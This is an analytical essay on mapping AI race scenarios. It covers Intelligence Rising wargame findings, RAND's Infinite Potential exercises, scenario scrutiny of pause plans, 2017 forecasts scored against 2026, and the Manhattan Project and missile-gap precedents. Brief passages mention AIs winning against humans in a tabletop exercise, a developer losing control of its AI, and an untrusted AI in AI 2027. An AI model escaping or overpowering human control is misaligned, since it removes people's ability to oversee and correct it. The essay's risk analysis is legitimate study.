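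Because players can try anything, the moderator has to judge on the spot what would follow. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator then announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. The link between the ban and an invasion was the moderator's opinion.

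#### What happened in 43 games

Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher facilitated 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024 and then pooled their recollections. When research was public, the companies almost always raced. They told governments that safety mattered but often neglected it. Stealing a rival's model or methods was one of the most common moves, and in quite a few games the losing side attacked the leader. The game's score for global stability typically fell from 7 out of 10 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

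More than one team often finished in the last turn. Each then rolled separately for safety, and a single failure meant a bad ending for everybody. If three teams each had an 80% chance of building a safe system, the chance that all three were safe would be only 51%. A scenario map that assumes only one team finishes would leave out this danger.

In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team that was about to deploy the chance to wait. No team delayed because of an immediate safety concern. Some players agreed to pause earlier, before anyone had reached AGI, and those games often ended better. It may be easier to stop while AGI is still some way off.

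Only a "few games" produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, and the paper gives no exact count. After an agreement, the facilitator could secretly ask each party whether it would comply. Cheating was easier if the parties had put little work into verification, and usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity cheated. Many negotiations began so late that the players ran out of time. The losing government's fear of living permanently under its rival's values was another obstacle. The facilitators came to think that a deal often needs to guarantee each state's autonomy no matter who wins.

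Governments usually initiated cooperation, either by taking over a company or by forming a partnership with it. The Chinese government and company teams tended to sit at one table and plan together without being told to. American companies kept secrets from their government much more often, and wanted favourable regulation in return for their help. They also argued with it over autonomous weapons, which some companies agreed to build in exchange for resources. Even in a partnership, the American company often kept the final decision on whether to deploy.

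#### How far to trust the games

Some of these findings come partly from the game's rules. American attempts to nationalise a company had to pass an extra check, which stood for opposition in Congress or a lawsuit, so nationalisation was harder in America. The designers also built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and governments were usually late, as would be expected. Asking players in secret whether they want to cheat may also give them the idea.

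The records are also incomplete, because the three facilitators filled in a form after only 17 of the 43 games. They had designed the game themselves and shared lessons while running it, so their observations aren't independent. The paper acknowledges these limitations.

The players' backgrounds may also shape the results. At least 39 games included people who worked, or were training to work, on AI or its governance, and five took place at effective altruism conferences, where concern about AI risk is common. The in-person games were in Europe, the United States and Singapore. Players portrayed China as at least as careful about safety as the United States, but this is mostly evidence of how Western players imagine China. Even American players struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to a president of the other.

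The finding that nobody delayed deployment is harder to dismiss, because players had that option and many of them worried about AI risk. Real executives might worry less and so be even less likely to wait. But a player near the end of a long session probably wants to see how the story ends, and a bad dice roll harms no one.

A finding like this should widen the range of estimates on a map instead of replacing the original estimate. In the earlier example of company C1, the chance of catastrophe was 28%, but it would be 40% if C1 never delayed. An analyst who had assumed that C1 would often delay now has a reason to show both figures and to look for real cases of companies delaying.

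#### War games of 2025 and 2026

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a game at RAND in which participants advised the US president. They first learned from American intelligence that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company announced that it had passed what it considered the AGI threshold and asked for government support.

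The participants' advice depended on what they already believed. Those who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. A map of this crisis therefore needs a branch for what the president's advisers believe about the advantage of building AGI first, and another for what China does. The game can't show how China would respond, because every participant was on the American side.

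RAND has since published reports on other games in the series. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) covers four runs. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) proposes better biological surveillance and monitoring of how dangerous capabilities spread. Both reports are more useful for testing the rogue-actor branches of a map than for studying rivalry.

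Testers can also replay a game with one assumption changed. In one exercise run by the AI Futures Project, a competent American president wanted to pause AI, and people kept control easily. In another, China's government wanted the pause, and the AIs won easily. The United States could offer China a share of a future that China otherwise expected to lose, but China had little to offer an American government that was ahead and unworried. This suggests that a map should record who proposes a deal. But each version was played only once, and Kokotajlo thinks the Chinese team could have played more boldly.

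Small samples are a general problem. If none of six games ends in an agreement, the true rate among players like these could be as high as 39%, because at that rate six games in a row would end without one about one time in twenty. Language models could play thousands of games cheaply, but more games would not correct a bias they all share. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, points out that when a model both plays an actor and judges the results, its output determines both what the actor tries and what happens in the game. Matlin also warns of a failure of strategic imagination, and argues that such games should not inform policy without a safety case that others can audit.

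Role-play is therefore good at finding moves that the mapmaker forgot. It is poor evidence of how often anyone would make them.

### Writing the plan out

Scenario scrutiny, as Kokotajlo's group calls it, involves trying to write a plausible story in which a proposal makes the world better. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends asking at every step what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium.

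Suppose the leading company plans to pause for six months if its best model fails a safety test, and a rival is two months behind.

- **January.** The model fails. The company's own staff ran the test, and the sales department says the test was faulty. The plan needs an outside evaluator.
- **February.** The company stops training. Its rival keeps going and draws level in April, with four months of the pause left. The plan needs to cover the rival too.
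- **March.** The rival promises to stop but won't let anyone into its data centres. Inspectors would need equipment that nobody has installed. The plan should have started with that.
- **August.** The six months are over and the model still fails. Nobody has agreed what happens now.

The plan still includes a pause, but it now also needs an evaluator, a second company, equipment installed in advance and a rule for ending the pause. The group had a similar experience with *AI 2040*. They wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause, then noticed that much of the technology for verifying one did not exist, so they went back and added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story.

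Sometimes a plan survives every step and still makes no difference. The group's example is a law that makes developers liable for harm. In the crisis of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has to choose between continuing with an AI it doesn't trust and losing its lead, and by then the threat of a lawsuit hardly matters. Liability might still prevent other accidents, and the group accepts that a modest policy doesn't have to solve the whole problem. But supporters of such a policy should describe a future in which it does matter and say how likely that future is.

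It helps to begin with a scenario that leaves out the policy being tested. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the UK's Government Office for Science, describes five futures that assume the government does not intervene. Officials can add a policy to each and see what changes.

One weakness of the equilibrium question, as a reader of the group's essay pointed out, is that leaders sometimes act out of pride or on a whim. The group answers that a writer may let an actor behave irrationally but should explain why. Another weakness is that nobody is there to object when the writer gives the rival a convenient motive, which is less of a problem in role-play.

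Passing the test shows only that a plan could work. The group compares it to a builder's blueprint, which a client should demand but not treat as a reason to sign the contract. Detail also makes a story easier to imagine, and people tend to judge easily imagined events more likely. *AI 2027* puts AGI earlier than its writers' median dates, which ranged from 2028 to 2035. A careful plan should also work if AGI arrives in 2035.

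### The 2017 assumptions marked against 2026

Rosa and colleagues published a list of the Tokyo workshop's assumptions about AI, each with at least one counter-assumption. Nine years later, we can check most of these assumptions against what has happened.

| Assumption in 2017 | Counter-assumption | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies are competing over narrow AI | They are competing to build AGI | The leaders compete over general models |
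| A widely recognised, winner-takes-all race to self-improving AGI will begin, possibly in 15 years | There will be no such race by then | The race is widely recognised; whether the winner takes all is open |
| AGI needs a large, well-funded project | A small group could manage it with a few insights, or by building on others' work | The first is right so far about leading, the second about following |
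| Talent is the main limit | Funding, computing, infrastructure and governments may also limit progress | The counter-assumption is closer |
| AI needs large datasets | It can learn from environments and a few examples | Developers use both large datasets and practice at solving problems |
| Lack of money or political leverage will keep AGI's creators in check | AGI can earn money | Money has not held back the leaders; chip supply and governments have more power to |
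| Self-improvement will bring steady or diminishing gains | It will speed up at some point | Open |
| AGI will be a single agent | It will be a set of parts | One general model can run as many agents working together |

The forecast of a winner-takes-all race should be scored as two claims, one that a race would start and the other that its winner would take everything. A recognised race started about six years before the suggested date of 2032. But open-weight models are still only months behind the best public ones, so no winner has taken everything. Someone who still expects a runaway lead could reply that it will come only when AI does the research without people. A scenario map should use separate branch points for when the race starts and how much the winner gains.

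Talent was a reasonable guess at the time. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising also saw its importance in 2019, when leading researchers at DeepMind attracted others who wanted to work with them. The facilitators later saw computing power as the dominant factor. Talent still matters for finding better methods, though AI now does some of that work.

Several rows depend on what counts as AGI. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that the term is deliberately vague, and that some people would say Claude Fable already qualifies. If they are right, the third row is settled. Otherwise, a small group could still reach AGI first, though that looks unlikely.

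The list pairs assumptions with their opposites, so it can hardly be wrong. If it had included probabilities, we could score its accuracy. A common method is to square the difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 for true, 0 for false), with lower scores being better. If we mark the claim about talent false, a forecast of 80% scores 0.64, a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 and a forecast of 20% scores 0.04.

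One correct forecast can also be luck. In the game Intelligence Rising, the designers made AI advance faster than they expected, partly to startle the players, and the exaggerated pace proved more accurate than their real estimates. They also paid little attention to start-ups, which went on to build many of the best products.

### Two races that rested on mistakes

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible and that Germany might be working on one. The fear was reasonable, because chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission the previous December. This fear drew many scientists into the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb. But in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and gave up control of the research. German scientists never achieved a self-sustaining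 chain reaction, a step the Americans reached in December 1942.

In late 1944, American investigators captured papers in Strasbourg and learned from them how far behind Germany was in building an atomic bomb. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the Manhattan Project around then because its original purpose was gone. Almost everyone else stayed, and the United States dropped two bombs on Japan the following August. By then the project had its own momentum and other purposes, so correcting the mistaken belief about Germany did not stop it.

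Fear of a "missile gap" began after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957. American intelligence thought the Soviets might have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years, Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet production, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. Satellite photographs helped to correct the error. In September 1961 American intelligence put the number of Soviet launchers at between 10 and 25, and the United States was well ahead. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union, knowing that it was behind and that the Americans knew it, put missiles in Cuba in 1962 and later built the large force that Americans had feared.

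A map of either race would have needed a branch in which one side discovers that its rival is not racing, and an honest guess at what would happen next. The same applies to claims about China. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, while the RAND game starts with an intelligence report that it is. The players had to decide whether to believe the technical claims behind the report before choosing a response.

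Repetition makes a report look stronger than it is. Suppose officials think there is an even chance that a rival has a secret programme, and that a report of one is twice as likely if the programme exists as if it doesn't. One report raises the chance to 67%. Three independent reports would raise it to 89%, but three reports that rely on the same informant should leave it at 67%.

Estimates can also understate a rival's progress. In July 1949 American intelligence thought the first Soviet atomic bomb would most likely come in 1953, but the Soviets tested one the next month. The missile gap alone is therefore a weak reason to dismiss a warning about a rival.

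The comparison with AI fails in several ways. Satellites could count missile sites, but a photograph of a data centre doesn't show what its computers are doing. Much of the AI race is also public, which the German programme never was. Companies sell their models, and anyone could download DeepSeek's R1, so the belief that companies are racing doesn't depend on spying.

A correct belief about a government may also go out of date faster with AI than it would have with the atomic bomb. Germany would have needed years to build the reactors and factories for a bomb, whereas China already has AI companies, researchers and data centres that the state could direct. A missile race based on a mistake left weapons that people could choose not to fire, but a developer that hurries to beat an imaginary rival might lose control of its AI.

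### Reviewing and revising a map

Someone reviewing another person's map can start with these checks:

- For each belief about a rival, what is the evidence, how old is it, and what would overturn it?
- Has somebody who knows the rival's country well played or reviewed its side?
- Does the author expect each step, or only hope for it?
- Could any actor do better by making a move that the map leaves out?
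- Will the tools that a plan relies on exist by the date it needs them?
- Do several sources that seem to agree all depend on the same one?
- Would the recommended policy still help if AGI came three years earlier or later?

When a warning sign appears, the reviewer should ask what else could have caused it. Suppose a map gives a 20% chance that China's government has begun a national AGI project, and Beijing then orders its companies to stop releasing model weights. If such an order is 60% likely with a project and 10% likely without one, the chance of a project rises to 60%. But if Beijing might well have given the order for another reason, such as stopping criminals from using the models, the order could be 30% likely without a project, and the chance of a project would then rise only to 33%.

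The new figure changes the estimates that depend on it, such as the odds that the United States starts its own national project. Estimates for unrelated branches, such as how long safety research takes, can stay the same. If the sign doesn't fit anywhere on the map, a state or an actor is missing and the analyst has to redraw that part.

The analyst should also decide in advance when to look for a second sign, such as China moving its best chips into one project, and lower the figure if it doesn't appear. Otherwise a single alarm can keep the figure raised for years. Keeping the old version, with its date and the reason for each change, lets people score it later. GO-Science used the same method for its new scenarios as for its 2023 set, which makes it easier to tell whether differences between them come from events or from a change in method.
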